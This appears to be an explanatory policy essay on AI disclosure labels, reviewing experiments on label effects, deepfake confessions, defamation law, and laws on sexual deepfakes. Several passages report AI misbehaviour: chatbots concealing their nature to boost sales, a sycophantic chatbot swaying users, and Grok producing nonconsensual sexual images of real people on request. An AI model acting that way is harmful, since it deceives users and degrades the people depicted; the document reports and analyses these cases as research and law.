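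The researchers wanted to know whether labels make people think harder about what is true or serve as a shortcut. The results suggest the second. Participants correctly rejected false claims with AI images 84.9% of the time if the image had a label and 82.1% if it didn't. But those in the groups with labels were also less likely to believe true claims with AI images, and more likely to believe false claims with human-made images, such as an old photograph of a real flood posted as if it showed this week's.

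The gains didn't make up for the losses. Höltervennhoff and colleagues measured how well people told true claims from false ones using *d′* ("d-prime"), defined as *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*). *H* and *F* are the shares of true and false claims that a person believes, and *z* converts each share into a position on a bell curve. Someone who believes true and false claims equally often scores zero. The average was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them. For a person with no leaning towards either answer, that means being right about 58% of the time instead of 59%. The drop is tiny and only just statistically significant, but legislators presumably hoped labels would help people tell true claims from false ones.

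The balance would change with the mix of posts. The survey used equal numbers of all four kinds. The shortcut would work well in a feed where nearly every realistic AI image accompanied a false claim, but it works less well as news outlets and charities begin to use AI images to illustrate real events.

Labels also reduced trust in true content in other experiments. Altay and Gilardi found that the label made headlines seem less accurate, whether they were true or false and whether a human or an AI had written them. Participants took "AI-generated" to mean that AI had produced the whole article without human involvement, not that the content was false. A label that described what the AI had done might therefore be fairer to a reporter who used AI only to polish a headline. The Debrief's *New Research Finds AI Labels Can Backfire, Making Misinformation Seem More Credible* describes a more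 troubling result, in which labels reduced trust in correct scientific information and made misinformation more credible. This is hard to reconcile with the larger experiments, in which labels made false claims less credible.

The penalty may also depend on what else people are looking at. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* describes an earlier experiment by Jakesch and colleagues with Airbnb profiles, all written by humans. Telling readers that AI had written a profile lowered their trust only when they believed they were seeing a mixture of human and AI profiles. A social media feed with labels on some posts is a similar mixture.

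### Unlabelled fakes gain credibility

If a platform labels some fakes, viewers may assume that it has checked the rest. Psychologists call this the implied truth effect. They first found it with fact-checking labels: putting them on some false headlines made the unlabeled false headlines more believable.

Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, looked for the same effect with AI labels. They showed 877 German Instagram users 12 posts, six with real news photographs and six with AI-generated or AI-altered images. Two groups saw a label on three of the six AI images, either "AI-generated" or "Misleading". Participants said whether the events shown had really happened. Both labels made the images that carried them seem less authentic, by about 0.27 standard deviations. The groups that saw labels also rated the unlabelled images as slightly more authentic than people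 who saw no labels did, but this effect was only about a fifth as large.

*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* also found that partial labelling made unlabelled content seem more authentic. According to Höltervennhoff and colleagues, Altay and Gilardi found no such effect for headlines. Images may differ from headlines because people tend to treat a picture as evidence that something happened.

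Greater trust in unlabelled images is good when the image is a real photograph, but it works against the purpose of labelling when the image is a fake that the platform missed. The net effect on fakes depends on how many of them carry labels. If a label makes a fake 0.27 standard deviations less convincing, and labels elsewhere make an unlabelled fake about 0.05 more convincing, labelling makes the average fake less convincing once it covers about one fake in six. Rijsbosch and colleagues found labels on 33% of the deepfakes in their searches on risky topics. At that rate, the average fake would become about 0.05 standard deviations less convincing, a fifth of the effect on a labelled fake.

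This rough calculation assumes that the effect on unlabelled fakes stays the same however many labels people see, and it treats all fakes as equally harmful. Someone who plans to publish a fake confession the night before an election will take more trouble to remove the marks than someone who makes videos of talking cats. The fakes that benefit from the labels on other posts may therefore be the most harmful.

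Labelling real photographs too could reduce the problem, since a missing label would then not imply that an image is either real or AI-generated. Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite YouTube's "Captured with a camera" notice as a promising example.

### Real recordings dismissed as fake

Legal scholars use the term "liar's dividend" for what people gain by dismissing a genuine recording as fake. The tactic works best if viewers already doubt real footage.

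There is good evidence that general warnings make people doubt real footage. Lewis and colleagues cite an experiment by Ternovski and colleagues in which telling people about deepfakes made them more likely to disbelieve the videos they then watched, whether real or fake. In the survey by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, one group saw a correct label on every AI image, yet 67.3% of that group said they had noticed AI-generated images without a label. The question itself may have prompted this answer, but at least some of them seem to have mistaken real photographs for fakes.

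AI labels on particular items appear to do less general damage. Wang and colleagues found that people were no more concerned about misinformation after reading one labelled article. But a single article is a weak test, and worrying about misinformation in general is different from refusing to believe a particular recording.

In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) report five experiments on more than 15,000 Americans that tested whether politicians benefit from falsely dismissing real scandals as misinformation. The false denials won back support when participants had read about the scandal, but mostly failed when they had seen it on video. Denials may work better against video now, because the experiments took place before anyone could make a convincing fake with a short prompt.

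Labels could influence such disputes in either direction. If a platform labels most fakes, people have some reason to trust an unlabelled recording, which makes a false denial harder to sustain. But if the platform labels a real recording as fake by mistake, the politician can cite the label to support the denial. Viewers can seldom correct a wrong label by looking closely. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* reports an experiment that recorded the brain activity of 30 people as they looked at real and AI-generated faces, some with the wrong label. The responses depended on the label and showed no clear difference between real and AI-generated faces.

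### Getting used to labels

In *AI Disclosure Labels Risk Becoming Digital Background Noise*, Irfan (2026) argues that people will stop noticing labels once they appear everywhere. He compares them with cookie banners, which were supposed to give people a choice about online tracking but mostly taught them to click "accept". He proposes requiring platforms to test their labels, for example by measuring how many users can explain what a label means and how many wrongly conclude that unlabelled content is authentic.

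Irfan's article is an opinion piece, and the main experiments can't settle the matter. Wittenberg and colleagues showed each participant one post, though they note earlier research suggesting that labels lose some of their effect with repetition. Höltervennhoff and colleagues showed survey participants a couple of dozen posts in about ten minutes, whereas an Instagram user might see that many labels every day for years.

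Familiarity with AI could also reduce the harm that labels do to honest articles. Half of the participants in the study by Wang and colleagues saw a short explanation of generative AI and its growing use in news before they read the article on basic income. For them, the label lowered the article's perceived accuracy roughly a third as much as it did for other readers. If the same happens as people get used to AI, labels may also do less to protect people from dishonest articles, since the harm and the protection both come from suspicion of AI.

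### When a chatbot says it is a chatbot

Disclosure can matter more in a conversation than on a post. *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019) studied more than 6,200 customers of a financial company who received sales calls from either a chatbot or a human. Chatbots that didn't disclose that they were chatbots sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When the same chatbot said at the start of the call what it was, purchases fell by 79.7%. Customers were curter with it and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic.

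Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) found that disclosure had a similar drawback in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*. Participants played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players do well if both cooperate but each can gain by betraying the other. Bots were better than human partners at getting people to cooperate, but only when people thought the bot was human. When the researchers disclosed that it was a bot, people cooperated less, and their prejudice persisted even as the bot kept cooperating.

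These penalties may have shrunk since 2019. Luo and colleagues found a smaller drop in sales among customers who had experience with AI, and far more people have that experience now. But a sales call still differs from a chatbot app, where people usually know what they are talking to and learn nothing new from a notice.

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested notices of that kind with 2,610 participants, who talked to a chatbot that flattered and agreed with them. Some saw no notice. Others saw a banner above the chat throughout, which either read "This chatbot is AI, not human" or gave a stronger warning, for example that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. The warnings changed how people saw the chatbot but not how much it influenced them. The result for policy messages was similar, in that readers believed the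 label but the argument still persuaded them.

### Who has a reason to hide AI?

The sales experiment shows how strong the motive to conceal a chatbot's identity can be. If disclosure cuts purchases by 79.7%, a chatbot that makes 100 sales when it identifies itself would make nearly 500 if it didn't. At a profit of $50 a sale, concealment would add about $20,000. A fine of $2,500 per violation, the maximum in Utah, would cancel that gain only if the state proved at least eight violations.

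A disclosure duty that the state enforces against everyone partly changes this calculation, because an honest company no longer loses customers to rivals that hide their bots. The industry may still sell less by chatbot than it would if customers didn't know they were talking to one. Whether customers lose out depends on why they hang up. Some may be rejecting a good offer out of prejudice, while others may have reasonably decided that they don't want a machine to sell them a loan.

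Companies might prefer to disclose late. Luo and colleagues found that sales fell less if the chatbot identified itself after the conversation. But companies can't wait where the law requires disclosure at the start, as Article 50 does in the EU.

The motive to hide the use of AI depends on what the AI is used for. A lobbying group that publishes a well-argued policy message has little to lose from a label, because the message will persuade people nearly as well with it. A charity that uses an AI image to illustrate a real famine has more to lose, since some readers will doubt the famine. A label would defeat the purpose of anyone who relies on a false belief about who is speaking, such as a scammer with a cloned voice. Scammers and others whose disclosure would protect people most are therefore the least likely to disclose voluntarily.

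### From experiments to real feeds

Labels probably affect beliefs less in real feeds than in these studies, because nearly all of the evidence comes from people taking surveys, who pay closer attention than people scrolling. Researchers also commonly drop participants who fail attention checks. Even so, some participants in the experiments by Wittenberg and colleagues said they hadn't noticed the label at first.

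Surveys also make people think about a claim's accuracy by asking them to rate it. If they have just seen an AI label, they may guess what answer the researchers expect. In a real feed, nobody asks, and viewers may never form an opinion about whether the claim is true.

The posts also differ from real ones. Pawelczyk and colleagues blurred account names and left out the number of likes so that participants would judge only the image and the label. This was a sensible way to isolate the label's effect, but real users also consider who posted something and how others reacted. A label on a close friend's post might have less effect than one on a stranger's, or it might be more of a shock.

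Platforms could answer many of these questions by withholding labels from a small random group of users, or by varying the wording between users, and then comparing what each group shares. Such a test would measure behaviour directly and could run long enough to show whether people stop noticing the labels. Platforms would still need a survey to find out what users believed.

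## Does a label protect the reputation of the person shown?

When a campaign releases a labelled deepfake of an opponent, viewers who read the label may still think less of her. In experiments, a warning usually removes only part of the damage, while a correction that sets out the facts sometimes removes all of it. But defamation law may treat the label as a complete defence.

### A fake confession

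In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) tested how far a warning protects someone who appears to confess in a deepfake video. They preregistered three experiments, recording their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting data.

In the first two, Americans watched a 60-second video of John Carter, a fictional local official, admitting that he took a bribe. The video looks like secret footage from a bar. An actor played Carter in the real version. For the deepfake, the researchers used software to replace his face with another actor's. In a control version, the noise of a slot machine drowned out the incriminating words.

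Some participants first read a specific warning that the video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video", along with a short explanation of deepfakes. After watching, everyone rated whether Carter was guilty of a crime, from −3 ("definitely not") to +3 ("definitely yes"). Zero meant "impossible to say", the sensible answer for anyone without reliable evidence.

Experiment 1, with 175 people, compared only two groups. The mean guilt score was −0.40 among those who couldn't hear the confession and 0.87 among those who watched the deepfake after the specific warning. The warned group also thought Carter less suitable for public office. Without an unwarned group, the experiment couldn't show how much the warning had helped.

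Experiment 2, with 275 people, added that group and several others.

| What participants saw | Mean guilt | Judged Carter guilty because of the video |
|---|---|---|
| Confession inaudible | −0.29 | 10% |
| Deepfake, no warning | 2.14 | 86% |
| Deepfake, generic warning | 0.73 | 63% |
| Deepfake, specific warning | 0.62 | 47% |
| Real video, no warning | 2.18 | 90% |
| Real video, generic warning | 1.49 | 82% |
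| Real video, specific warning (false) | 1.29 | 66% |

Mean guilt was −0.29 without an audible confession, and the unwarned deepfake raised it by 2.43 points to 2.14. With the specific warning, it was 0.62. The warning therefore removed about 63% of the rise, leaving 0.91 points. Each group had only 34 to 48 people, so the 63% is a rough estimate. Sampling error in the remaining 0.91 points alone means the warning could have removed anything from about a third to nine-tenths of the rise.

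The generic warning, which only asked people to be aware that deepfakes exist, removed about 58% of the rise in guilt ratings. Yet people who read it were no more likely than unwarned viewers to think this video was a deepfake. They seem to have become more cautious about video confessions in general, since the warning also lowered guilt ratings for the real video. Clark and Lewandowsky advise against such warnings because they could increase distrust of genuine footage.

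The false warning on the real video lowered mean guilt from 2.18 to 1.29, which suggests how much a mistaken label could help a guilty official.

Experiment 3 used a less serious accusation and newer technology. Clark and Lewandowsky showed 223 people in the UK a video in which Amelia Palmer, a fictional vegan influencer, confesses that someone saw her eating meat. An AI tool trained on a three-minute recording of the actor generated the deepfake. Without a warning, 87.5% of viewers believed the confession because of the video, compared with 56% of those who read the specific warning first. Mean guilt in the warned group was 1.04. The experiment had no version with the confession removed, so we can't tell what share of the damage the warning prevented.

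### Viewers who believed the warning

Some participants may have doubted the warning. To check this, Clark and Lewandowsky separately analysed the warned viewers who said afterwards that the deepfake was fake. In Experiment 1, these 52 people gave a mean guilt rating of 0.87, the same as the whole warned group. In Experiment 2, the 47 who accepted either the generic or the specific warning averaged 0.43, compared with −0.29 in the control group. The 30 in Experiment 3 averaged 0.67. In each experiment, roughly half of these viewers still relied on the video to conclude that the person was guilty.

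This is the most striking result for disclosure law, because these viewers had apparently understood what a label is meant to tell them. But the researchers appear to have counted anyone who answered "maybe yes" as believing the video was fake. Someone who thinks a confession may be fake can reasonably think the man may be guilty. The result would be more convincing if it also held among viewers who were certain the video was fake.

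Many viewers also relied more on the video itself than on the warning. In Experiment 3, 24 of the 30 who recognised the deepfake pointed to something in the video, such as a visual flaw, and only six mentioned the warning. As deepfakes improve and such flaws disappear, viewers will have to rely on the label.

Clark and Lewandowsky also caution that what they call "nested fiction" may have affected their results. Carter is an invented man, and the video is fake even within the invented story. Participants may have judged him as they would a character in a film, whom viewers can consider guilty of murder while knowing that the film is fiction. The researchers found no sign of this confusion in participants' written explanations, but they couldn't rule it out. They also asked about guilt straight after the video, so the experiments don't show how long the suspicion lasted.

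### Why an accusation can outlast its correction

Psychologists found similar results with written reports long before deepfakes. Information tends to keep shaping people's judgement after they learn that it is false, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. *The continued influence effect and situation models* describes a typical experiment. Participants read that a waterworks shut down because a company dumped toxic chemicals in the water. The report later says there was no evidence against the company, but participants continue to hold it responsible.

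One explanation is that people build a mental model of what happened. If a correction removes the cause, it leaves a gap, and they may prefer a false explanation to none.

*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, each with 1,250 people in the UK. Everyone read about a fictional hit-and-run crash. Most participants then watched a deepfake podcast clip in which a woman says she saw a local politician, Christian Whittaker, driving the car. Whittaker doesn't appear in the clip, so a deepfake can harm a person without copying their face or voice.

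The warning was stronger than an ordinary AI label because it said the content was "likely to be false". In Experiment 1 it lowered guilt ratings, but not to the level given by people who had only read about the crash. The wording may partly explain the remaining difference, since "likely" means the accusation could still be true.

Spearing and colleagues also tried to make the witness less credible. Based on earlier research, they expected British participants to trust her less if she had an Indian accent. Instead, the participants found her more convincing with that accent, perhaps because they could more easily hear the flaws in an AI voice with a British accent.

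In Experiment 2, a voiceover introduced the witness either as a respected doctor or as a publicity seeker with old fraud convictions. The warning again reduced the deepfake's effect only partly, and it reduced it less when the voiceover had discredited her. Together, the warning and the damaging introduction removed only about half of the effect that the deepfake had when the witness seemed credible and no warning appeared.

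Whittaker's case fits the idea of a gap in a mental model, because the deepfake identified him as the driver and the warning offered no other suspect. News that the police had charged someone else might have cleared him more effectively, since alternative explanations can eliminate the continued influence of misinformation about events.

Claims about someone's character seem easier to take back. Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Did he or didn't he?*, gave participants 27 short statements about a man called John. One was damaging, for example that he had an affair with his best friend's wife, and some participants later read that it was false. The retracted claim still lowered their opinion of John in one of the three experiments, but in the other two they discounted it completely.

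Those retractions said outright that John did not do what the earlier statement claimed, which an AI label doesn't do.

### Fact-checks of real politicians

Real politicians differ from Carter and John because voters already have opinions about them. A team led by Michael Hameleers of the University of Amsterdam tested deepfakes of two well-known politicians in *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (2026). The researchers questioned more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands three times within a week in 2021, according to Petrova's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (2026).

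In the American deepfake, the Democrat Nancy Pelosi seemed to sympathise with the rioters who broke into the Capitol. In the Dutch one, Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, gave an extreme speech against immigrants. Participants found both videos much less believable than genuine speeches, but their opinions of the politicians still fell. The drop was largest among the politicians' own supporters, since opponents already had a low opinion of them.

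A fact-check shown immediately after the video made the participants who saw it even less likely to believe the footage but didn't restore the politician's standing. A media literacy warning before the video had almost no effect.

The fact-checks rebutted the statements in the videos point by point, which may be part of the reason. A disappointed supporter would have a reason to think well of Pelosi again if shown that she had condemned the Capitol riot, but not if shown only that the fake Pelosi was wrong about it.

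The damage had largely faded by the end of the week, but participants saw the deepfake only once or twice, and among Americans a second viewing made the damage worse. A campaign could show an attack ad every day, or release a deepfake too close to an election for the damage to fade before people vote.

Dan (2025), in *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, reached a more hopeful conclusion about fact-checks. In an experiment with 2,085 people, fake videos implicated an innocent politician in a scandal about sex, corruption or prejudice. Videos made with AI and those made with simpler editing both worsened viewers' attitudes to the politician and made them less willing to vote for him or her. A journalistic fact-check substantially reduced the harm and sometimes eliminated it.

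The two teams may disagree because they tested different kinds of accusation. A journalist can establish that a politician didn't take a particular bribe, and a voter who accepts this has no reason left to hold the bribe against them. The impression left by an offensive speech is harder to undo. But the experiments also used different politicians, videos and corrections, which could also explain the disagreement.

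Other evidence doesn't settle the matter. *Deepfaked online content is highly effective in manipulating people's attitudes and intentions*, an early series of seven studies with 2,558 participants, found that neither knowing about deepfakes nor detecting one protected viewers from its influence. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, a review of 22 studies, found some evidence that deepfakes change beliefs about politicians and celebrities, but concluded that the findings conflict too much and the methods vary too widely to be sure.

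### Debriefs and labels

A full debrief seems to do more than a label. In *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* (2025), Murphy, Ching and colleagues asked a first-year undergraduate to make deepfakes about invented political scandals with easily available tools, then tested the deepfakes on 443 people. In some cases they reduced stated intention to vote for the politician by up to 20%, but they weren't consistently more effective than plain text.

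The deepfakes also created false memories. Hedrih (2025) reports in *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters, but may not beat plain text* that 14% of those who received an audio or video version said they remembered the invented event, compared with 6% of those who read about it. A higher-quality version made with a paid service raised this to 25%. Only one of the two Irish politicians lost support.

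The researchers debriefed everyone at the end. In a follow-up with 300 people, they found no lasting measurable change in beliefs or memories. Some of the damage might have faded without a debrief, as it did in the American and Dutch experiment, but the result still shows that a convincing deepfake doesn't always do lasting damage.

Greene and Murphy (2023) describe a thorough debrief in *Debriefing works*. After an experiment with invented news stories about COVID-19, they showed participants each fake again, told them that the researchers had made it up, and supplied the facts. One story linked the programmers of Ireland's contact-tracing app to Cambridge Analytica, a company notorious for misusing Facebook data. In the debrief, the researchers said that no such link was known.

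A week later, 1,547 participants' truth ratings for the fake stories had fallen from 28.9 to 20.6 on a scale from 0 to 100, and false memories had become rarer. Greene and Murphy debriefed everyone because they didn't want to leave anyone uncorrected during the pandemic, so they can't say how much of the improvement came from the debrief. Even after a second debrief, 11.5% of participants said that they both remembered and believed the story about the app.

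Shorter debriefs often fail to undo the effects of misinformation. In *Improving debriefing practices for participants in social science experiments*, Clayton, Porter and colleagues (2024) found that misinformation about COVID-19 vaccines raised vaccine hesitancy by 14.3 percentage points. Among people who received a standard debrief, hesitancy was still 8.4 points higher than among those who never saw the misinformation.

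The researchers then tried a more demanding version. Immediately after answering questions about the misinformation, participants read a detailed fact-check and had to tick a box affirming that they had seen false information. Their beliefs became more accurate by over two points on a seven-point scale, while a standard debrief had no discernible effect. Some participants may just have given the answer they had been asked to affirm, and Clayton and colleagues leave open whether the change was sincere and how long it would last.

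A debrief differs from a label in several ways that could matter. In a debrief, the people who made the fake admit it and explain why they made it, which leaves little room to suspect that the footage is genuine. They also say what is true. Participants have to read the debrief to finish the study, whereas people can scroll past a label.

A campaign that runs a deepfake attack ad may accept a law that makes it print "AI-generated" in the corner, but it is very unlikely to tell viewers that its opponent never took a bribe. A platform could come closer to correcting the false claim, because it has a record of which accounts played the video. It could send them a still from the deepfake with a short statement of the facts, but someone would first have to establish those facts. The correction might also introduce the accusation to people who had scrolled past the video.

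### When is a labelled fake defamatory?

Defamation law allows people to sue over false statements of fact that damage their reputation. An unlabelled deepfake confession fits this description well, because it presents an invented confession as real. In the United States, a public figure must also prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. This is normally hard to prove, but someone who fabricates a confession knows that it is false. The main question is therefore whether a label stops the video from stating a fact.

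The leading American case on parody is *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988). *Hustler* had published a mock liquor advertisement in which Jerry Falwell, a television preacher, describes a drunken sexual encounter with his mother. Small print at the bottom read "ad parody—not to be taken seriously". The jury rejected Falwell's libel claim because nobody could reasonably have understood the advertisement to describe real events, but it awarded him damages for emotional distress. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the award. It held that public figures can't recover damages for emotional distress caused by such a publication unless it contains a false statement of fact made with actual malice.

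The story *Hustler* attributed to Falwell was so outrageous that readers hardly needed the small print to know it was invented. A video of a politician quietly admitting that he took a bribe is believable, so viewers would need the label to know it was fake. If a court finds that a large notice at the start of the video would make this clear to reasonable viewers, the politician probably can't sue over the claim that he confessed. Under *Falwell*, a claim for emotional distress would probably fail too.

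Carter might still sue over the claim that he took the bribe. A television documentary can accuse a real person of murder in a scene played by actors, and viewers understand that the scene is staged but the accusation is serious. A labelled deepfake can work the same way. If a narrator says that Carter took $50,000 from a developer and the fake Carter then admits it, an "AI-generated" label doesn't withdraw the accusation. A notice that "John Carter never said this, and there is no evidence that he took a bribe" would withdraw it, but would also defeat the purpose of the ad.

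A closely related English case about labels on fake images is *Charleston and Another v News Group Newspapers Ltd and Another*, which the House of Lords decided in 1995. Two actors from the soap opera *Neighbours* sued the *News of the World* for printing pictures of their faces on the near-naked bodies of models who appeared to be having sex. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the pictures came from a computer game, and the article described the actors as the game's unwitting victims.

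The actors argued that some readers would have seen only the pictures and the headline and assumed that they had posed. The House of Lords dismissed the claim because, according to a law report in The Independent, a publication has a single meaning in libel law, the one a reasonable reader would take from the whole of it. The explanation in the text therefore protected the newspaper even if some readers never read it.

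US consumer law is much stricter than English libel law, since the FTC doesn't assume that accurate text corrects a false headline. A label that most viewers overlook could therefore fail to protect an advertiser from the FTC but still help the maker of a deepfake defeat a libel claim in England.

English courts don't always accept that an explanation cancels the defamatory meaning of the words it accompanies. Lawyers call the damaging words the "bane" and the correction the "antidote". In *Mitchell v Faber and Faber Limited* (1998), an appeal judge said that a judge should rule only in the clearest cases that the context removes the defamatory meaning, and that the question should generally go to a jury. A faint label in the corner would be a weaker antidote than an article whose text explains the fake.

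A label can counter a video's defamatory meaning only if it stays with the video. Someone who reposts the video without the label can't rely on it, because the new audience never saw it. But the person shown would then have to find and sue the reposter, who may be anonymous or have no money.

### Damage without a false statement

Courts ask what a reasonable viewer would understand from a video, which can differ from what psychologists find that actual viewers conclude. In Clark and Lewandowsky's Experiment 2, 47% of people who read the specific warning judged Carter guilty because of the deepfake. If a court held that a reasonable viewer would accept the warning, a real official in Carter's position could lose his case even though nearly half the audience thought he was a criminal.

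He could offer a survey as evidence of how viewers understood the video, as companies do in trademark disputes over disclaimers. But a survey may not be enough. In *Charleston*, the actors lost even on the assumption that some readers had drawn the wrong conclusion, because those readers hadn't read the whole article. A court could similarly decide that viewers who ignore a prominent warning are unreasonable.

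In the experiment with Pelosi and Buma, many viewers doubted that the speeches were real but still thought less of the politicians. This poses a deeper problem for defamation law, because a lawyer would struggle to identify a false statement that these viewers had believed, and the law gives no remedy for a change of feeling by itself.

Courts have good reasons not to close this gap completely. Satirists want people to think less of their targets, and if a drop in approval were enough for a lawsuit, politicians could sue over any effective cartoon. But a cartoon that exaggerates a politician's real record at least gives voters something true to consider, while a fabricated confession to a bribe gives them no evidence.

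Even a successful lawsuit would usually come too late. The harm to Pelosi and Buma had largely faded within a week, long before a court could have ruled. If an election had fallen within that week, damages awarded later couldn't have restored the votes they lost.

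## Which harms remain when nobody is deceived?

In early 2026, people used Grok, xAI's chatbot, to make sexual images of real people without their consent. Many asked for the images in public replies on the social network X, where Grok posted the results. Anyone who read the exchange knew that AI had made the picture, so a label would have added no information. The people in the images objected because they had never agreed to appear in such pictures.

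### Sexual deepfakes

Suppose a man makes a sexual deepfake of a colleague, writes "AI-generated" across the top and posts it in the office group chat. The label spares her the harm of people thinking she posed for it, but her colleagues have still seen a realistic sexual image of her. She had no say in whether it was made, and she can't control who saves it or passes it on.

Rothman (2026), in *Reframing Deepfakes*, argues that unauthorised deepfakes can humiliate and degrade people even when the public isn't deceived, though the scale of the harm may differ. That seems right in the office case. If her colleagues had believed the image, she would have had to deny it as well as live with it.

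Research on victims fits this account but doesn't isolate the effect of labelling images as fake. McGlynn and colleagues (2021), in *It's Torture for the Soul*, interviewed 75 people in the UK, Australia and New Zealand who had suffered image-based sexual abuse. Many described a rupture in their lives and relationships, and a continuing fear that the images would resurface. However, much of this abuse involved genuine images, to which such a label would not apply.

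The U.S. Senate's *DEFIANCE Act of 2025*, a bill that would let victims sue, contains similar findings about isolation, depression and withdrawal from online life. It also states that the harms "are not mitigated through labels", which is a judgement by legislators rather than the result of a study.

An experiment on public opinion supports the same conclusion. In *Deepfake Privacy*, Kugler and Pace (2021) asked a representative sample of American adults to judge deepfake videos made without consent. Participants found pornographic deepfakes no less wrongful when they were labelled as fictional, although labelling made other kinds seem substantially less wrongful. The participants were onlookers, so their answers measure moral judgement and not suffering, but they suggest that most people think sexual deepfakes are wrong for reasons other than deception.

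The law mostly leaves crude drawings alone. One reason to treat a labelled deepfake differently, even when nobody believes either, is that a realistic image shows viewers what looks like the person's own body. Legislators also want to leave room for caricature. But cartoons can humiliate people too, so a law limited to realistic images leaves some victims without a remedy under it.

### The EU ban

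Since 2 December 2026, the EU has prohibited marketing, putting into service or using an AI system that generates or manipulates realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's consent. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* added this ban to Article 5 of the AI Act, which lists forbidden practices. A parallel provision covers child sexual abuse material.

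The European Commission's proposal of November 2025 didn't include the ban, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a law firm's summary. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, each added a version in March 2026. The Grok images had appeared between those dates. The regulation doesn't name Grok, but it cites the "deployment and widespread use" of such systems as a reason for the change, so the scandal very probably played a part.

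In the European Parliament's *AI Act* press release, Michael McNamara, one of the Parliament's two lead negotiators, said that the purpose of nudification apps is "humiliating, degrading and objectifying" people, overwhelmingly women. A user can do all of this with an image that everyone knows is fake.

Consent must be freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit, and it must cover generating the image. A woman who posts a holiday photograph hasn't agreed to let anyone undress her in it, and a performer who agreed to one sexual image hasn't agreed to a second. A company may offer a system designed for intimate images, but it needs a reliable way to collect and prove the consent of the people shown. The regulation also allows medical uses, such as anatomical simulations.

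The ban doesn't mention labels, and a label would have little effect on whether an image meets its definition of "realistic". An image is realistic if it credibly shows the person's face, voice or body, however absurd the setting. A lifelike nude of a minister on the moon would therefore count, but a cartoonish or physically impossible body would not. Labelling the moon image "AI-generated" wouldn't make the body less lifelike or mean that the minister had consented.

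A provider breaks the ban if it builds a system for making such images, as the companies behind "nudify" apps do. The provider of a general image generator breaks it only if users can foreseeably and repeatedly produce the images without significant technical modification and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. Safeguards could include cleaning the training data, training the system to refuse, filtering its output and acting on reports of misuse. A provider with good safeguards isn't liable merely because one ingenious user gets past them, but it must take reasonable steps to correct the problem once it knows.

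Grok as it worked in early 2026 might well have failed this test, since users got the images just by asking. But many of the pictures reportedly put women in bikinis or underwear, and the ban doesn't cover partly nude images that don't reveal intimate parts. Those women hadn't consented either, and they would have to rely on other laws, such as national rights over a person's image.

Before the regulation was final, AlgorithmWatch's *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026) urged legislators to limit the ban to systems without adequate safeguards, and warned of side effects on open-source AI. The regulation broadly follows the suggestion. It also makes what counts as a reasonable correction depend partly on how the provider released the system. This matters for open-source models because a developer can't patch copies that people have already downloaded.

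The man in the office may escape this ban because it forbids deployers to use a system to make such images, and someone who acts out of spite or for amusement probably isn't a deployer. Criminal law would then have to deal with him. A 2024 EU directive on violence against women gives member states until June 2027 to make it a crime to produce and publish sexual deepfakes without consent where this is likely to cause serious harm.

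The Article 5 ban should matter more to the companies that supply the tools. They face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, more than twice the maximum for failing to label a deepfake.

### Could a label defeat the American laws?

The U.S. *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes it a federal crime to publish a sexual deepfake of an adult online without consent if the publisher intends or causes harm. Psychological harm counts, so prosecutors don't have to show that anyone believed the image was real. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor. Platforms must also remove intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies.

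The Act's weak point is its definition of a "digital forgery", which must be "indistinguishable from an authentic visual depiction" when a reasonable person views it as a whole. The Act has no clause on labels. The man in the office could argue that his image, viewed as a whole, includes the words across the top, and that a reasonable person who reads them can tell it from a photograph. He could add that courts traditionally resolve real doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour.

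Prosecutors would have the better argument that a caption doesn't take a picture outside the definition. The definition depends on whether the picture looks authentic, and a caption doesn't change how the face and body look. On the defendant's reading, anyone could avoid the law by adding a two-word caption, which would defeat the purpose of an Act concerned with consent and harm. A court would probably agree with the prosecutors, but Congress could have removed the doubt by adding a sentence.

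The Senate's DEFIANCE Act covers images that are labelled as fake. Its definition requires an image to be indistinguishable from an authentic one, but such an image counts even if a label, accompanying information or the context indicates that it is fake. Posting the image on a website devoted to fakes would therefore be no defence.

The clause applies to images that already meet the definition, so a lawyer might argue that an image with a label across it never did. A court would be unlikely to adopt that reading, because it would leave the clause with almost no effect. Clumsy fakes are a more serious gap, because a reasonable person could tell them from photographs even without a label. They may therefore fall outside the definition, although the victim might still be recognisable.

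| Rule | Test of realism | Does the text deal with labels? |
|---|---|---|
| EU ban in Article 5 | The face, voice or body looks or sounds credible | No, but the definition makes them largely irrelevant |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | A reasonable person can't distinguish it from an authentic image | No, which leaves room for an argument |
| DEFIANCE Act (not yet law) | The same | Yes, a label is no defence |

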